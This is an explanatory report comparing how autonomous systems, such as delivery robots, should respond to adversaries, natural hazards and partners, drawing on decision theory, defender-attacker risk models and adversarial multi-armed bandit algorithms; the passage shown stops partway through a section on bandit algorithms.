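# Should Autonomous Systems Behave Differently Against Adversaries Than Against Natural Hazards?

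## What separates an adversary, a natural hazard and a partner

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that choose their own actions from what they observe. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language-model agents, which use a text-generating model to carry out tasks such as sorting email. The rule by which a system turns observations into actions is its policy, which it now usually learns in training. Some of the problems that arise after training come from weather, wear and noisy sensors, and others come from people or machines that gain when the system fails. Researchers in several fields have asked whether a system should behave differently in these two situations, and whether trained systems do.

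A delivery robot carrying takeaway food along the pavement might be blocked by a fallen branch, someone trying to steal the food, or someone who has stopped to lift the robot over a kerb. A simple obstacle sensor registers much the same thing in each case, though the sensible responses are very different. The robot should steer around the branch and hold still for the helper, but holding still is probably the worst way to respond to the thief.

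Real robots can meet people who help them and people who obstruct or attack them in the same afternoon. In The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), a passer-by in Los Angeles finds a robot face down on the pavement, sets it upright and sends it on its way. Three hours later, he sees another pedestrian kicking the same robot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026) describes a group of children who surrounded a robot, which stopped until an adult shooed them away to clear its path.

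### Reaction and interest

An adversary, a natural hazard and a partner differ in whether they react to the system's policy and in whether their interests oppose, are unrelated to or match the system's.

An adversary can react to a robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, while a natural hazard reacts only to the actions themselves. A branch moves when a robot pushes it, and it moves the same way whatever rule led the robot to push. A thief who has noticed that these robots stop for anyone in front of them will stand in front of one. If the company reprograms the robots to reverse, the thief will bring a friend to block the robot from behind.

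A natural hazard is a source of harm that is not trying to defeat the system. An adversary is an agent that gains when the system loses and chooses its actions accordingly. A partner is an agent whose success partly or wholly coincides with the system's.

| Interests | Does not react to the policy | Reacts to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | A wire strung across the pavement overnight | A thief |
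| Unconcerned | A fallen branch, a storm, a worn tyre | A curious pedestrian |
| Partly shared | A driver who never looks at other traffic | A selfish driver |
| Shared | A wheelchair ramp | A passer-by who lifts the robot over a kerb |

The distinction helps predict whether a fix will last. After delivery robots crashed into glass bus shelters, the operator Serve Robotics changed its software so that its robots slow down near them, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. That fix should keep working because bus shelters don't adapt to it, but a fix against thieves may stop working if they change their tactics.

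Many cases don't fit neatly on the grid. A selfish driver wants the gap in the traffic but doesn't want a crash, so the driver's interests conflict with the robot's over who goes first and coincide over everybody arriving safely. The driver also reacts to the robot, and will never yield if the robot always does. By the definitions above, the driver is an unhelpful partner, not an adversary. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty*, a paper that matches kinds of problem to methods of solving them, defines an adversary more broadly. Its "known adversary" is a rational agent that pursues its own objectives and only "possibly" reduces ours, which would include the driver. This matters because the paper's remedies for a known adversary include misdirection, which makes sense against a thief but would be dangerous at a junction.

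Pedestrians who step in front of a robot to see what it does are reacting to its policy, but they have no stake in its failure. Avride, a robot maker, told Fox News in *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas* that such "testing" is an expected phase wherever robots are new, though the company was answering questions about vandalism and so had some reason to stress curiosity. Protesters are harder to classify. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the arrest of a retired professor who had peacefully protested against the robots in her neighbourhood. Her interests were directly opposed to the robot's task of getting past her, but she did not want the food, and it would have been a serious mistake for the robot to respond to her as it would to a thief.

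The wire across the pavement, like a fallen branch, does not react to the robots. The person who strung it does, but between encounters, having watched the robots yesterday and planning to see tomorrow whether the wire worked. Whether a threat counts as reactive can therefore depend on the period considered.

### Decision processes and games

The standard mathematical model of a system with no other decision-maker present is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, and reinforcement learning methods search for one by trial and error. P may be unknown to the system and may make bad outcomes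 likely, but it does not change when the policy changes.

A Markov game has at least one more decision-maker, with its own actions and its own reward. The next state now depends on both choices, P(s′ | s, a, b), where b is the other agent's action. Suppose that the other agent follows a fixed policy and picks b in state s with probability π(b | s). The system can then average over what the other will do:

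Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all b

If the other side's policy is fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. A vandal who kicks one robot in ten at a certain corner, whatever the robots do, can be modelled in the same way as weather. The game needs separate treatment only when the other side changes its policy in response to the system's. Causal modelling relies on a similar assumption of a fixed response. Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* that standard causal models, which predict the effect of an intervention, typically assume that nobody will react intelligently to frustrate it.

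The type of game depends on how the agents' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. All other games are general-sum, and the agents' goals in them range from nearly opposed to identical. General-sum games include social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does, as when drivers push into a merging lane. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of interacting AI systems along similar lines. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, as when two robots in a corridor dodge the same way, and suspicion would not help them. Agents with different goals can fall into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as rival sellers in a market, can collude.

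Self-play trains a policy against or alongside copies of itself. Adversarial training uses a second process to optimise an opponent or inputs to make the policy fail. Either method can leave a system with habits suited to the agents or inputs it met in training, and these habits may appear in settings where they were not trained. Experiments on driving policies and language models have tested for this.

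### Three rules for choosing

A system that does not know what it is facing needs a rule for choosing anyway. Write L(a, θ) for the loss from action a when the true circumstance is θ, and p(θ) for the probability of that circumstance. Maximising expected value means choosing the action with the smallest average loss:

minimise over a: Σ p(θ) · L(a, θ), summed over all θ

Minimax ignores the probabilities and chooses the action whose worst possible loss is smallest:

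minimise over a: the maximum over θ of L(a, θ)

Regret is the gap between the result obtained and the result of the best alternative in the same circumstances. Minimax regret makes the largest such gap as small as possible:

minimise over a: the maximum over θ of [L(a, θ) − the minimum over a′ of L(a′, θ)]

The mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind in "Games against nature" (1954). *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) cites his work when it adapts minimax regret to choosing training environments for learning agents.

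Invented dollar losses for the blocked robot show how much the rules can differ. Locking down means sealing the lid, sounding an alarm and calling a human operator.

| Action | Branch | Helper | Thief | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 1 | 40 | 4.00 | 40 | 24 |
| Detour | 3 | 5 | 22 | 4.72 | 22 | 6 |
| Lock down | 14 | 14 | 16 | 14.08 | 16 | 13 |

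The averages assume that 4% of obstructions are thieves, 48% are branches and 48% are helpers. Under that assumption, waiting has the lowest expected loss, locking down has the lowest worst-case loss (minimax), and the detour has the lowest maximum regret (minimax regret). The robot that locks down incurs a loss from doing so at every branch it meets, and its average loss is about three and a half times that of the robot that waits.

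A robot that maximizes expected value can still act defensively. With the same losses, the detour becomes the best choice on average once thieves make up about 8% of obstructions, and locking down becomes best above 62.5%. But the 4% figure depends on how the robots behave. If thieves learn that the robots wait, more thieves will come, and the figure that justified waiting will no longer hold. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who knows the policy and can pick any circumstance, the worst case is what happens, so minimax is the right calculation rather than a pessimistic one. That reasoning doesn't apply to a storm, which doesn't choose the worst case, or to a partner, who wouldn't want to.

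### The argument among risk analysts

Terrorism analysts have disagreed about whether to treat an attacker's decisions like natural hazards. They inherited their method, probabilistic risk analysis, from safety work on engineered systems such as nuclear plants. It assigns probabilities to the threat and to the target's vulnerability, and combines them with the consequences. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010), a bioterrorism paper by Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley of the US Military Academy, compares this method with a model in which the attacker makes decisions. Its main finding, according to the Newswise announcement *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, is that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate the danger.

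Their alternative is a defender-attacker-defender model, in which the defender prepares, the attacker observes and picks an attack, and the defender responds. In its simplest form, the defender chooses the preparation that minimises the loss, assuming that the attacker will maximise it and that the defender will then limit the damage as well as possible. Parnell and his co-authors preferred this model partly because past frequencies are a poor guide when intent and capability change, and because the targets of different adversaries can have very little in common. They still recommended the older method for assessing adversaries' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of an attack.

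Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to a risk estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this can make a competent estimate wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. One attacker avoids the top two because he expects defences there, avoids the bottom two because they are too hard to carry out, and chooses the middle one. The attacks the experts ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. Another attacker has no idea what will work, so he copies the option the experts rate most likely to succeed. That ranking comes true, but it would have done so even if the experts had chosen it at random.

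The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) observes that an analysis which ignores attackers' reactions will overstate a defence's value if they can switch to another target, and understate it if the defence would have deterred them. The council also cautions against treating "adversary" as another word for "threat without data". Its example is an earthquake that breaches the levees of California's Sacramento-San Joaquin delta and lets salt water into a supply on which Los Angeles depends. The records are inadequate because nothing like this has happened before, but the earthquake is still a natural hazard because nobody chooses when it happens.

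Researchers disagree about whether adversaries need a different method. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, a commentary replying to Parnell and colleagues, counts decision trees as part of probabilistic analysis and defends its use for terrorism. Reinhardt and Jha, in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, argue that the failures critics describe come from poor practice, not the method. They treat game-theoretic models as approximations to a Bayesian ideal, in which the analyst assigns probabilities to what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and updates them on evidence. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, take the opposite view, calling defence against an adaptable opponent a problem of game theory rather than decision theory.

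The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because a careful Bayesian can replace p(θ) with p(θ | a), the probability of each circumstance given the system's own policy, and still minimise expected loss. Evidence can inform these probabilities. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, for example, estimates attackers' preferences partly from al-Qa'ida's past responses to defences. Conditioning on the policy makes no difference for a storm, but the Bayesian cannot omit it for an adversary, because most of the problem is predicting how the adversary will respond to that policy.

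### Two questions, two errors

The best behaviour can be the same against a hazard and an adversary. A sturdy lid, for example, keeps out both rain and thieves. The National Research Council notes that because nobody can forecast when an earthquake will strike, planners have concentrated on making buildings and services less vulnerable, and that counter-terrorism might borrow this approach.

Only experiments can show whether training produces systems that behave differently against adversaries than against natural hazards. Even if a robot should treat thieves and branches differently, it might have learned a single response to both. It might also have learned two responses but be unable to tell when to use each.

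A system can mistake chance for malice or malice for chance. A robot makes the first mistake when it locks down because of a branch, and a similar one when it sounds its alarm at a helper. It makes the second when it waits for a thief to move. A system that tries harder to avoid one error will usually make more of the other. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) therefore requires analysts to allow for both false alarms and missed signals when they update a probability after a warning.

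Suppose the invented robot has a detector that flags 90% of thieves and 10% of everything else. Thieves make up 4% of obstructions, so only about 27% of flagged obstructions are thieves. That probability is high enough to justify a detour but far too low for locking down.

In *Risk and decision-making for extreme events*, Stewart sees mostly the first error in public policy. He argues that worst-case thinking about both terrorism and climate leads to wasteful spending, and that ordinary cost-benefit methods suit both. This is a fair warning about minimax, but a cost-benefit calculation still needs estimates of attack probabilities. A robot that overreacts to branches loses about the same amount each time, because branches don't learn from its response. The second error can lead to growing losses, because a thief who gets away with the food learns that the method works.

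## How the best defence changes when the threat can choose

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan the use of limited resources, have compared the best defence against chance with the best defence against an attacker. In the simplest version of the problem, a defender divides a fixed budget among several sites. The defender could be a government guarding cities or a patrol robot dividing one night between two warehouses.

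Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how best to divide a defence budget among sites for both kinds of threat. The best plan against chance concentrates the budget on the sites where it prevents the most harm, while the best plan against an attacker spreads it to lower the loss at the most vulnerable sites. Dividing the budget in proportion is common in practice but optimal in neither case.

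### Two sites and one unit of protection

Suppose that a strike on site A costs 100 and a strike on site B costs 60. The defender has one unit of protection and can divide it between the sites in any way. Protection cuts a site's loss by 50 per unit spent there. If x is the part of the unit that goes to A, the remaining losses are:

Loss from a strike on A = 100 − 50x

Loss from a strike on B = 60 − 50(1 − x) = 10 + 50x

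A natural hazard hits A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.6, and neither site the rest of the time. The expected loss is:

0.2(100 − 50x) + 0.6(10 + 50x) = 26 + 20x

The expected loss is smallest, at 26, when x is zero, so the whole unit goes to B. A is the more valuable site, but a unit used there reduces the expected loss by only 10, compared with 30 at B.

An attacker who sees the defences will hit the site where the loss would be larger. If all the protection is at B, the attacker hits A and the defender loses 100. Moving protection to A reduces this loss until, at x = 0.9, an attack on either site would cause a loss of 55. Moving any more would raise the loss at B above 55, so x = 0.9 is the minimax plan.

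| Plan | Protection at A | Protection at B | Expected loss from the hazard | Loss to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against chance | 0 | 1 | 26 | 100 |
| Best against an attacker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 | 55 |
| In proportion to value | 0.625 | 0.375 | 38.5 | 68.75 |

Using the wrong plan increases the loss by 18 against the hazard and by 45 against the attacker. The proportional plan is never the worst of the three, but a defender who knows which threat is coming can always do better.

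Governments use proportional rules anyway. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Congress created a fund to help states prepare for terrorism and other emergencies. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) reports that more than a third of the money was split equally among the states and the rest was divided by population. Neither rule depends on where the likely targets are or how much good the money does there.

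The plan against an attacker equalises the remaining losses at the two sites, not the spending. "Spreading" is therefore a slightly misleading word for it, since nine-tenths of the protection goes to A. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives the general rule. Let b be a site's unprotected loss, a the reduction per unit spent, and θ a common level of remaining loss, set so that the spending uses up the budget. The defender spends (b − θ)/a at every site where b is above θ, and nothing elsewhere. In the example, (100 − θ)/50 + (60 − θ)/50 = 1, so θ is 55. A defender with less than 0.8 of a unit would spend all of it at A, because A's remaining loss would still be above B's 60.

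Against a random threat, the defender ranks the sites by the probability of a strike times the reduction in loss per unit, and protects them in that order. Site B would receive 1.2 units, enough to eliminate its loss, before site A received any.

The advice to concentrate depends on each added guard doing as much good as the last. If a site's first guard is more useful than its tenth, a defender facing chance will spread guards out too. The two plans usually still differ, because a defender facing chance moves guards around until the last one at each protected site saves the same amount on average, while a defender facing an attacker moves them until the remaining losses are equal across the protected sites.

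### An attacker who chooses how hard to try

The attacker in the two-site example chooses only where to strike. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose the amount of effort as well, and let the defender divide spending between terrorism and natural disasters. For a single target, the two sides' utilities are:

Attacker: P₁(a, d₁) · u_A − g_A(a)

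Defender: [P₁(a, d₁) + P₂(d₂)] · u_D − g_D(d₁ + d₂)

Here, a is the attacker's effort, and d₁ and d₂ are spending on protection from attack and from natural disaster. P₁ and P₂ are the corresponding probabilities of damage. The attacker gains u_A from a successful attack, the defender's u_D is negative, and the g terms are the costs of effort and spending. Adding the probabilities ignores the small chance that both threats cause damage. The game is not zero-sum, because each side bears its own costs and the two may value the target differently.

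P₂ depends only on what the defender spends, but P₁ also depends on a, which the attacker can change after seeing d₁. Zhuang and Bier illustrate this with the formula P₁ = a / [10(a + d₁ + c)], where c is the security that the target already has. The probability of damage can never exceed 10%, however hard the attacker tries. If each unit of effort costs the attacker one unit of utility, the best amount of effort is:

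a = √[u_A(d₁ + c)/10] − (d₁ + c), or zero if this is negative

The table shows the results when u_A is 400 and c is 1. The last column is a forecast that assumes the attacker's effort stays where it was before the defender spent anything.

| Spending on protection | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Forecast with effort unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 9 | 10.0 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
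| 24 | 6.6 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 39 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |

The first nine units of protection nearly double the attacker's effort. With no protection, the attack's chance of success is already close to its 10% ceiling, so more effort would add little. Protection lowers that chance, which makes extra effort worthwhile. Past nine units, effort achieves too little, so the attacker cuts back and gives up at 39 units. The forecast therefore overestimates the benefit of moderate protection and underestimates the benefit of protection strong enough to end the attacks.

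Whether protection initially increases the attacker's effort depends on how much the attacker values the target. In this version of the model, an attacker who values success at less than 10c never attacks. Between 10c and 40c, effort falls from the first unit of protection. Above 40c, effort rises before it falls. Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender needs intelligence about how attackers will respond to protection as well as which targets they prefer. They offer the model for qualitative insight rather than for setting budgets, because its functions are hard to estimate.

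### Deterrence

The order in which the two sides choose also matters. In Zhuang and Bier's simultaneous game, neither side knows the other's decision when it makes its own. In their sequential game, the defender spends first and the attacker sees the result. Going first cannot hurt the defender as long as the attacker has a single best reply, because the defender could choose the same spending as in the simultaneous game.

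Going first also makes deterrence possible. In one of Zhuang and Bier's cases, a successful attack is worth 25 to the attacker and is a loss of 500 to the defender, and c is again 1. By their formulas, a defender whose spending is secret spends about 1.3 and still expects to lose about 2.4 to attacks. If the attacker can see the protection, the defender spends 1.5 and the attacker stays away. Secret protection cannot deter completely in this model, because if the attacker were certain to stay away, the defender would spend nothing, and an attacker who expected that would attack.

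Complete deterrence can also cost too much. When success is worth 500 to the attacker, complete deterrence requires 49 units of spending, more than the roughly 43 the defender would expect to lose with no protection. The defender does better to spend less and accept some risk.

Defenders can deter an attacker by means other than protecting targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) also considers the attacker's opportunity cost, which is whatever the attacker gives up or risks by attacking, such as foreign aid or safety from retaliation. Raising this cost may do more good than hardening targets when there are too many to harden. If the opportunity cost is low, raising it makes protection more useful, because protection can then be enough to deter the attacker. If it is already high, attacks are unlikely and protection is mostly wasted, which is why countries spend so little on defending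 themselves against their allies.

A hurricane doesn't weigh striking against other options, so a sea wall doesn't make one less likely to form. Money spent on defending against natural hazards can only reduce the damage.

### Displacement

Protecting one site can send an attacker to another. In Bier's model, the attacker and defender may value sites differently, and the defender isn't sure what the attacker wants. If heavy protection at a minor site would push the attacker towards one the defender values more, the defender may prefer weaker protection at the minor site, even when stronger protection is free.

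Bier gives the example of an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If attackers switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the technology is a good purchase for the owners of the tallest towers but does little for society. Owners who decide independently will tend to overspend, because some of what they buy only moves the risk to their neighbours, who then buy more protection.

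Displacement can also change how much a defender should spend on natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier give an example where costs rise steeply with total spending. With only one target, the defender spends 1 on protecting it against terrorism and nothing against natural disaster. When they add a second target that the attacker values thirty times as highly, the attacker puts all effort into it, and the defender spends 0.4 on protecting the first target against natural disaster and 0.5 on protecting the second against terrorism. Zhuang and Bier suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasise terrorism so much more than natural disasters, though they exempt intelligence and border security from this criticism.

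Defences against natural hazards can also shift harm elsewhere, as when a levee that keeps a river out of one town floods the next. But engineers can calculate where the water will go from the shape of the land, and its path doesn't depend on which town has the most to lose.

### Secrecy and randomising

GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a notice about a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, points out that defenders can inform, deceive, deter or distract terrorists but cannot do any of these to hurricanes. Informing and deceiving conflict, so a defender has to decide what to reveal.

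In both Bier's model and Zhuang and Bier's, the defender generally does better by publicising its defences, but both models assume that protection can be finely divided and that each extra unit does less good than the one before. Bier's main counterexample is air marshals, the armed guards who travel on some flights. A flight either has a marshal or doesn't, so if there aren't enough marshals for every flight, it makes sense to hide which flights have them.

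The two-site example shows how much this can help. Suppose the unit of protection is a single guard, who can't be in two places at once. If the attacker can see where the guard is, the best place is A, and the defender loses 60 when the attacker strikes B. The defender can do better by drawing lots each morning, sending the guard to A nine times in ten and keeping the result secret. The defender then loses 55 on average whichever site is attacked, the same as when protection could be divided. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker. Drawing lots doesn't help against the hazard, because the expected loss is 26 with the guard at B and 46 with the guard at A, so any mix of the two is worse than always guarding B.

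Bier describes other situations in which openness can backfire. Some attackers don't know which sites are valuable and might infer this from the defences. Computer security teams exploit the same ignorance with "honey pots", worthless machines that appear to hold valuable information. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge. A defender who has spent money badly also has a reason to keep the spending secret.

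### Threats that are only partly strategic

Many defenders face attackers and natural hazards at the same time. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses such mixed threats using the example of public health, which is at risk from both bioterror attacks and natural outbreaks of new diseases. Powell also considers measures that protect every site at once, such as border defence. Zhuang and Bier find, in a result they describe as similar to Powell's, that a defender who spends on defence against both should continue until the last unit spent brings the same benefit against each. The benefit against the attacker has to include any change in the attacker's effort.

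Some spending protects against both adversaries and natural hazards. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) let the defender choose among protection against terrorism only, against natural disaster only, or against either. Stockpiled antibiotics might be an example of the last. A terrorist can still respond to all-purpose protection by changing how fiercely to attack, which a disease would not do.

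An attacker may also be only partly strategic. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, assume that a terrorist is strategic with probability q. A strategic terrorist observes the defences and hits the city with the largest expected loss. A non-strategic one hits cities with fixed probabilities, as a natural hazard does. The government minimises:

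q × (largest expected loss at any city) + (1 − q) × (average expected loss under the fixed probabilities)

If the attacker and the hazard of the two-site example are combined in this way, the defender should put all the protection at B when q is below 2/7 (about 29%) and use the 0.9 and 0.1 split when q is above that. The best plan jumps from one to the other because every unit of protection does the same amount of good. Shan and Zhuang assume diminishing returns, and their plans change more gradually.

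One application of the model covers 47 US urban areas. It uses estimated property losses ranging from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno, and a real federal budget of $675 million. In one illustration, non-strategic terrorists attack only New York and Chicago, with equal probability. If all terrorists are non-strategic, the government should protect only those two cities. If 80% are strategic, it should protect six cities, because San Francisco and others would otherwise be easy targets.

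Shan and Zhuang also compared the consequences of being wrong. In their main cases, a government that assumed every terrorist was strategic did at least as well as one that assumed none were, if the probability of a non-strategic terrorist was at most 73%. The corresponding figure in the two-site example is 5/7, or about 71%. When they varied the budget from nothing to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. These results support planning for an attacker when the two possibilities seem about equally likely, but not when nearly all the danger comes from chance.

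### Should unknown probabilities make nature an opponent?

The case for planning against chance seems to depend on knowing the probabilities, and nobody knows them for rare disasters. That may not be enough reason for the defender to prepare for the worst, as if nature were an opponent.

The defender may not need exact probabilities, which weakens this argument. In the two-site example, moving the whole unit from B to A changes the expected loss by 50 times the difference between B's probability and A's, so the defender only has to know which site the hazard is more likely to hit. A rough flood map could show that. If the original probabilities were right, a defender who ignored the map and planned for an attacker would expect to lose 44 instead of 26.

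Treating nature as an opponent also means assuming something about it, often something odd. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum's method gives the attacker's best strategy when neither side can see the other's choice. In the example, that strategy is to hit A and B with equal probability. The defender's 0.9 and 0.1 split is therefore a best plan against a hazard only if the hazard is equally likely to hit either site. A defender who uses this split when the evidence points to B is ignoring that evidence.

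Even a defender who knows nothing about whether the hazard will hit A or B need not use minimax. Let x be the share of protection at A. If the hazard hits A, the defender's regret is 50(1 − x), because the best plan would have put all the protection at A. If it hits B, the regret is 50x. A defender who uses minimax regret therefore divides the protection equally, and the largest regret is 25. Under the minimax plan, the regret is 45 if the hazard hits B.

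*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2015) uses a different method, info-gap theory, to allocate spending when probabilities are unknown. It starts from a best estimate and a loss the defender can accept, then looks for the plan that stays within that loss even if the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the defender is sure that the hazard has a 0.8 probability of hitting one of the two sites, but is unsure how that probability is split between them. The attacker-proof plan has an expected loss of 44 whatever the split is, so it suits a defender who can accept 50. A defender who can accept only 40 should put everything at B, which stays within the limit as long as the probability of a strike on A is no higher than about 0.36. Uncertainty about the split can therefore justify the attacker-proof plan, but only for a defender who can accept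 an expected loss of 44.

The best defence against an attacker is sometimes also the best against a hazard. If the hazard has a 0.4 chance of hitting each site, the expected loss is 44 for every split, so planning for an attacker does not increase it. Shan and Zhuang also found that the two defences matched when non-strategic terrorists were equally likely to attack any of the 47 cities. In their model, each extra dollar removes a fixed share of a city's remaining loss. With equal probabilities, it therefore reduces expected loss the most in the city where the remaining loss is largest, which is also where a strategic terrorist would strike.

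The size of the budget can also determine whether the defender needs to know which threat is coming. If the hazard is more likely to hit A than B and the defender has less than 0.8 of a unit, both plans put everything at A. With 3.2 units, the defender can eliminate the losses at both sites, whichever threat comes.

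## Learning to act without knowing which kind of threat is present

The defenders in the previous section chose one plan and kept to it. A system that faces the same choice many times can learn from the results, and may not need to know in advance whether chance or an opponent produces them. Researchers study this problem with a simple model called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler with several machines must repeatedly choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

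Suppose a company's delivery robots can take either North Street or South Street. For each order, the company picks a street and finds out whether the meal arrives, but not whether it would have arrived by the other street. Each street is an "arm", each order is a round, and the reward is 1 if the meal arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Regret over T rounds is the total reward the company would have earned by always using the best single street, minus the total it actually earned.

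### Fixed odds and rigged odds

In the stochastic setting, each arm pays at random with fixed odds. Suppose that 90% of meals arrive by North Street and 80% by South Street, so the gap between the arms, Δ, is 0.1. The company doesn't know these figures. UCB1, the standard algorithm for this setting, picks the arm with the highest value of:

average reward so far + √(α ln t / 2n)

Here, t is the round number, n is how many times the algorithm has picked that arm, and α is a constant. The second term is large when n is small, which favors streets the algorithm has rarely tried. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) shows that this method's regret grows like (log T)/Δ, and that no algorithm that learns well under all fixed odds can have regret that grows more slowly than logarithmically.

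In the adversarial setting, the rewards can follow any pattern, including one chosen to hurt the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare it to a rigged casino, where the owner sets what every machine will pay in every round. UCB1 can do very badly here because it is predictable. A thief who knows the results so far can do the same calculation and wait on the street that UCB1 is about to pick. The thief takes every meal, although the other street is clear each time. One of the two streets must have been clear in at least half the rounds, so the regret is at least T/2. The same strategy works against any rule that doesn't randomise.

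Exp3, the standard algorithm for the adversarial setting, chooses a street at random, using an estimate of each street's total losses to set the probabilities. The company only learns about the street it used, so when a meal is lost, Exp3 divides the loss by the probability with which it chose that street, adds this to the street's total, and adds nothing to the other street's total. If it had a 10% chance of choosing South Street, a meal lost there counts as 10. Such losses occur only a tenth as often as they would if every robot went that way, so the estimate is right on average. The probability of choosing a street is proportional to exp(−η × its estimated total loss), where η is a small number that controls how fast the algorithm learns.

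Exp3's regret over T rounds with K arms is at most √(2TK ln K) against any pattern of rewards, so always taking the same street would not have done much better against the same pattern of thefts. But a thief who knows Exp3's probabilities, though not the result of each draw, can steal at least half the meals on average by waiting on the likelier street.

The table compares how fast regret grows in the two settings when the gap is 0.1. It leaves out constants, so its values are not forecasts of actual regret.

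| Rounds | Fixed odds, UCB1: (ln T)/0.1 | Any rewards, Exp3: √T | Always using the worse street, fixed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 184 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

Over a million rounds, a company that used Exp3 when the odds were fixed would lose perhaps several hundred more meals than it had to, while one that used UCB1 against the thief could have a regret of 500,000 meals. If these were the only two algorithms, Exp3 would be the safer choice unless an opponent was very unlikely.

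Bandit researchers use "adversary" more broadly than this report does, to mean whatever sets the rewards when they don't follow fixed probabilities. An "oblivious" adversary sets all the rewards in advance and never reacts to the learner, so the term can describe changing weather as well as an enemy. Only an "adaptive" adversary responds to what the learner does.

### Testing for an opponent

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) presents SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal), an algorithm designed to have low regret in both stochastic and adversarial settings without advance information about which one it is in. SAO acts as if the odds were fixed, keeps testing that assumption, and changes its behaviour if a test fails.

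In the exploration phase, SAO picks each street with probability one half. The phase ends when the difference between the streets' estimated success rates is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

In the exploitation phase, SAO mostly uses the street that looks better, say North Street, but still tries South Street occasionally. If exploration lasted τ rounds, the probability of trying South Street in round t is τ/2t. After 10,000 rounds of exploration, this would be one order in 20 at round 100,000 and one in 200 at round 1,000,000. These trials are rare enough to cost little if South Street really is worse, but they still supply the data for two tests after every round:

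- North Street's estimated lead must stay between a third and five-thirds of the threshold that ended exploration. An opponent who starts attacking on North Street will shrink the lead.
- Two estimates of each street's success rate must agree. One is the plain average over the orders sent that way. The other weights each result by the inverse of its probability, as Exp3 does, to estimate the street's success rate over all rounds. If South Street becomes safer late on, the few late trials change the weighted estimate much more than the plain average, and the two diverge.

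If either test fails, SAO switches permanently to the adversarial phase, where it runs a version of Exp3. A false alarm therefore worsens its performance for all the remaining rounds.

The tests must be strict enough that an opponent who keeps passing them can't do much damage, but loose enough that random variation alone almost never causes a failure. Bubeck and Slivkins call this an "attack-defense" tradeoff and were surprised that so few trials of the worse arm were enough to meet both conditions.

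SAO can be used without knowing the setting, but its regret grows faster by logarithmic factors. With fixed odds, it grows like log² T instead of log T, and in the adversarial setting like √T · log^1.5 T instead of √T. For a million rounds, these extra factors are about 14 and 51. The constants are also large. With those used in the two-arm proof, exploration could not end within a million rounds, however different the streets were. Bubeck and Slivkins described SAO as a "theoretical proof of concept".

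### Doing without the switch

Later algorithms don't need to decide which setting they are in. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use the same kind of loss estimates as Exp3 but turn them into probabilities with a different formula:

probability of an arm = 4 / [η(L − x)]²

L is the arm's estimated total loss, η is 2/√t, and x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

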